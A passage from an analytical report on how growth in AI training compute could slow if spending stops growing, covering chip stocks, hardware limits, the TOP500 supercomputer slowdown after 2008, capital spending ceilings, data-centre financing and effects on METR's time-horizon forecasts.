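|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 167 | 2.50 times | 165 | 2.50 times |
| 1 | 140 | 307 | 1.84 times | 302 | 1.83 times |
| 2 | 196 | 503 | 1.64 times | 492 | 1.63 times |
| 3 | 274 | 777 | 1.55 times | 750 | 1.53 times |
| 4 | 384 | 1,161 | 1.49 times | 1,095 | 1.46 times |
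| 5 | 538 | 1,699 | 1.46 times | 1,532 | 1.40 times |

The stock keeps growing quickly at first because it is small compared with what the frozen budget buys. In the first year, the budget adds 140 units to a stock of 167. Retiring chips after five years removes little computing power at this stage, since the oldest chips were bought when purchases were much smaller. By the fifth year, every chip in use was bought after the freeze, and the stock grows at the same rate as price-performance.

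Over the five years, the stock grows about tenfold, compared with 98-fold if purchases had kept rising 2.5 times a year. Even if spending halved instead of freezing, the stock would grow by a factor of 1.42 in the first year. Josh You of Epoch AI argues that the real industry's stock could likewise keep growing for years under flat spending, and that a slowdown would not be a "wall".

The example assumes that owners have enough electricity and space for every old chip. If they had to switch off old chips to make room for new ones, growth would fall sooner.

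### How long single runs could outpace the stock

A developer's largest run can grow faster than the world's stock of chips if the developer takes a larger share of that stock. At the pace in You's illustration, a third faster than the stock, two companies with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute would have all of it after about five and a half years. The five best-equipped laboratories, which together had about 38% at the end of 2025, would have all of it in a little over three years at the same pace.

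A spending freeze would use up this room much faster. If the stock grew 1.84 times in the first year and 1.64 times in the second, two companies growing 4 times a year would see their combined share of it rise from 20% to 43% in the first year and reach 100% before the end of the second. They would probably have to stop well before that. Epoch AI notes that long-term contracts already commit much of the world's cloud capacity to other users, and that buying out those contracts could be expensive.

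A developer can also use a larger share of its compute for the final training run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimated that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if the developer's total compute grew more slowly.

OpenAI used about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Final training runs took about a tenth of its research spending in 2024, and research took about half of its compute in 2025, so a final run might use 5% of the company's compute. If OpenAI raised its share of the world's compute to 33% and the final run's share of its own compute to 25%, the run could grow 15 times as much as the world's stock of AI compute. After a freeze, a run growing fivefold a year would have to outgrow the stock by a factor of 8 in two years and 27 in three. By this rough calculation,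 the two increases could sustain that growth for about two and a half years, but they would leave a smaller share of OpenAI's compute for experiments and for serving users.

Longer training runs can add little more compute for now, because runs are approaching the length at which a developer does better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. But in the forum essay *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) expects runs to lengthen once computing systems grow more slowly and training methods settle down. If algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3, the formula for the longest worthwhile run would give about 17 months instead of 8.6. That would double a run's compute, but only once.

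### Whether hardware would keep its pace

Much of the gain in chip speed has come from shrinking transistors, which cannot get smaller than a few atoms. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when this source of progress will end. Its model relates the speed of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to their transistor size and number of cores, which together explain almost all of the progress in that period.

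The model extends both trends until each reaches a limit. Transistors stop shrinking, probably at between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Chip makers can then still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until a core has about the minimum it needs to work well. In 1,000 simulated paths, the median dates for the two limits are 2030 and 2033. GPUs stop improving between about 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. If chip prices then also stayed constant, a flat budget would buy the same amount of compute each year.

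Those dates are probably too early for AI training. The model excludes Tensor Cores and, because it measures 32-bit performance, misses the gains from narrower number formats. These two changes supplied much of the recent improvement. The model also leaves out chips with several layers of circuits and entirely different kinds of computer. On the other hand, it assumes that transistors will keep shrinking at their past pace until they reach the limit, although Epoch AI acknowledges that research may become harder or its funding may stop growing.

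The model's estimate of computation per dollar also seems to contain an error. Epoch AI gives 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar at the limit, assuming a chip lasts three years. But one such chip would perform about that many operations in three years, so the figure is right only if the chip costs a dollar. For a $1,000 chip, the figure would be 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP per dollar.

Other estimates of how much further hardware can improve vary widely. The chip industry's 2022 roadmap, quoted by Epoch AI, forecasts that transistor shrinking will level off around 2028. In *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, Veedrac (2021) argues against an early end to shrinking, and Epoch AI summarises the essay's estimate as a further 20- to 100-fold gain in transistor density. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra expected computation to become about a million times cheaper than it was that year before the price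 levelled off. If computation per dollar grew 1.41 times a year, that would take 40 years.

A spending freeze could slow hardware progress. One commenter on Nesov's essay argued that each new generation of chips probably needs more research money than the last, and that this money depends on chip sales. If sales stopped growing, the commenter reasoned, research budgets would too, and progress might nearly stop. Nesov replied that this effect had not obviously been a major factor in the past, and that research funded by the current boom would take years to reach products.

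Nesov's reply has some historical support. GPU price-performance improved by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year during the 2010s, when even the largest training runs cost very little. However, sales of phones, games consoles and other computers also funded chip research in those years, so the record does not show what would happen if the whole industry's revenue stopped growing.

Falling profit margins would have the opposite effect for a time. When demand exceeds supply, a chip designer can charge far more than its chips cost to make, and weaker demand would push prices down. The same commenters disagreed about how much developers could save. One estimated that a data centre would cost 30% to 60% less if Nvidia lost most of its margin. Nesov first treated 60% as the maximum saving, but later put Nvidia's margin at about 25% of a data centre's cost.

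A 25% cut in cost would let each dollar buy 1.33 times as much compute, which equals about ten months of progress at 1.4 times a year. A 60% cut would let it buy 2.5 times as much, or 2.7 years of progress. If prices fell by 60% over five years, compute growth on a flat budget would rise from 1.41 to 1.69 times a year for those five years, then return to 1.41.

Google's chips give some idea of the possible gain. In Epoch AI's sales data, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought about 2.5 times as much performance as one spent on Nvidia's GB300. The GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit, while the TPU's price includes none for Google, but this explains only part of the gap because the chips' designs also differ.

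Falling profit margins may even be necessary to sustain the recent pace. Another commenter on the essay, whose model for the next few years uses the same growth factors as Dean's forecast, expected the speed of a given area of chip to grow by a factor of about 1.25 a year until 2045 and manufacturing to become about 5% cheaper each year. Together, these would raise performance per dollar by a factor of 1.31 a year, doubling it every 2.6 years. The commenter reached 1.4 only by adding a one-time fourfold fall in chip prices as Nvidia's margin shrank.

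### Supercomputers after 2008

Supercomputing may be a precedent. The TOP500 list, published twice a year since 1993, ranks the world's 500 fastest known supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a large system of linear equations. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) found that performance grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008. After that, the speed of the slowest machine on the list grew by a factor of only 1.55 a year.

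The researchers, who edit the list, also measured the speed and number of processors in new machines, excluding machines with GPUs or other special processors. The share in the last row comes from the logarithms of the two growth rates above it.

| Measure | Until 2008 | From 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of a system, growth a year | 1.91 times | 1.55 times |
| Doubling time of performance | 13 months | 19 months |
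| Speed of each processor, growth a year | 1.45 times | 1.45 times |
| Number of processors, growth a year | 1.29 times | 1.07 times |
| Processor speed's share of growth | 59% | 85% |

Processors therefore kept improving at the same pace on this test, while systems almost stopped getting larger. This looks much like a shift to hardware-dominated growth. However, processor counts are only a rough guide to spending because prices can change.

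Erich Strohmaier's explanation gave more weight to chips (The Next Platform, 2019). Until the mid-2000s, chip makers could raise a processor's clock speed without increasing its power use, because smaller transistors needed less power. This effect, called Dennard scaling, broke down between about 2005 and 2007. Makers then added cores to each chip instead of making each core faster.

Both accounts can be right. Linpack makes good use of extra cores, so it shows no slowdown in processors, but most programs gain less from twice as many cores than from a clock twice as fast. According to Strohmaier, commercial buyers care about value for money, and when new machines disappointed them, they bought smaller ones or none. The smaller gains from new chips would then have held back purchases as well.

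Public laboratories, by contrast, had fairly stable yearly budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two until they could afford the larger machine they wanted. Because their machines dominate the list's combined performance, growth in that total did not slow until 2013, five years after growth in the slowest machine's performance did. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* adds that some buyers held back their budgets while waiting for a new class of machine.

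The recession that began in 2007 may have contributed at first, but the slower growth lasted long after it ended. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, found no definitive cause but pointed to the cost of electricity and to data centres that could not supply power for larger machines. He also cited two forecasts of yearly growth in spending on supercomputer servers. One had fallen from 7.3% in 2012 to 5.8% in 2017, and the other from 7.0% in 2010 to 4.7%, although the 7.0% figure covered more than servers.

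If those forecasts were roughly right, supercomputer budgets were growing only slightly faster than the economy. Strohmaier told Data Center Knowledge that the list's performance has grown about 40% a year since 2013, which is a doubling every two years. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) and *Green HPC* (2024) also report a break in the trend in 2013, followed by growth close to Moore's law. Supercomputing is the best real example of what the arithmetic predicts for AI, though the spending figures are forecasts, not records of what buyers paid.

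The combined performance of the TOP500 list grew 31% in the year to November 2026, a rate that doubles it every 2.6 years. It rose from 14.99 exaflop/s (10^18 FLOP/s) in November 2025 to 18.74 in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It then rose only 4.4%, to 19.57, by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Only 27 of the 500 machines were new in November, the fewest ever. The list's publishers blame competition from AI data centres for memory and other parts, not slower technical progress, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

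### When spending growth might end

Global capital spending on AI is now almost 1% of world output. If it keeps growing by a factor of 1.7 a year, it will reach 3% of output in about two years and 10% in about four and a half. A limit on that share anywhere between 3% and 10% would end the fast growth between about 2028 and 2031.

The leading laboratories could reach a limit sooner. Epoch AI calculates that once they use most of the world's AI compute, capital spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep growing fourfold each year, even with better chips. At the hardware rates in the first table, spending would have to multiply by 2.7 to 3.1 each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, even the lower rate gives about $20 trillion in 2030, more than half of current US output. Epoch AI therefore expects the laboratories to slow down, take over most of the industry's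 compute, or both within a few years.

Nesov reaches a similar date from the cost of single computing systems. He estimates that the computing speed of the largest training system grew about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55 times a year, while its cost grew 2.35 times a year. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks developers could not afford unless AI had become far more capable. Without further growth in funding, compute would grow only 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase he projects from 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

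He later brought that date forward to about 2045, because AI companies would probably still get richer. He used the dot-com boom as a comparison. The largest projects around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion a year. That is three to four times as much, or growth of about 5% a year. For AI, he allowed for budget growth of 10% a year. Combined with hardware progress of 1.4 times a year, this doubles training compute every 19 months. He expected a slump in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level.

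*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also predicts slower growth, based on OpenAI's reported projections of its compute spending up to 2030. If operations per dollar keep improving as they have since 2018, the company's compute will grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

The paper estimates how such a slowdown would affect AI's abilities, using the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. In the paper's model, it depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. If compute for training and experiments takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon. An agent that completes month-long tasks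 with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. If AI systems could find better algorithms without much more compute for experiments, their abilities could keep improving quickly after growth in compute slowed. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules this out. They tested one of its predictions on two families of language models and found it broadly consistent with the results, but do not consider this evidence decisive.

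Investors may also slow spending because large projects take longer to show results. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product. Buying chips worth up to $1 billion takes about six months, while a $300 billion expansion would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. If investors wait to see whether one expansion pays off before funding the next, spending must grow more slowly.

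Epoch AI estimates that these delays would postpone OpenAI's first trillion-dollar stock of computing equipment from about 2030 to about 2035. A five-year delay seems too long. The stock would have to grow about 67-fold from $15 billion, or 1.8 factors of ten, so a delay of one year per factor of ten would add less than two years. Most of the five-year delay therefore depends on how the delays build on one another. Epoch AI also assumed growth of 2.2 times a year, but OpenAI has moved faster than that and planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026.

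Access to credit does not yet seem to be a limit either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt financing for data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced this expansion when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion of the total for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the debt from the lease payments. The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

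Much of this lending relies on support from Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom would cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The main part of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Google gives similar support to the data centres.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading laboratories' compute. The lenders and Broadcom want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which could take nearly $700 billion at the first deal's cost. But Broadcom and Google earn money from the same boom whose failure they are insuring against, so their promises could lose value just when lenders needed them. Debt also lets a company spend future revenue early, but that revenue still has to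 arrive. If it does not, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns, companies may sharply reduce their investment, and training compute would then grow much more slowly.

AI might instead raise economic growth enough to pay for much larger budgets. In GATE, an economic model of AI investment, the optimal investment in AI is already $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Epoch AI calls that result dubious, because investors do not know what returns to expect and the model largely ignores the time needed to build factories and data centres. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

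Faster economic growth would shorten the doubling time only somewhat. If budgets kept a constant share of an economy growing 10% a year, and hardware improved by a factor of 1.41 a year, compute would double every 19 months. With economic growth of 30% a year, it would double every 14 months. To keep compute growing fivefold a year without raising AI's share of output, the economy would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year.
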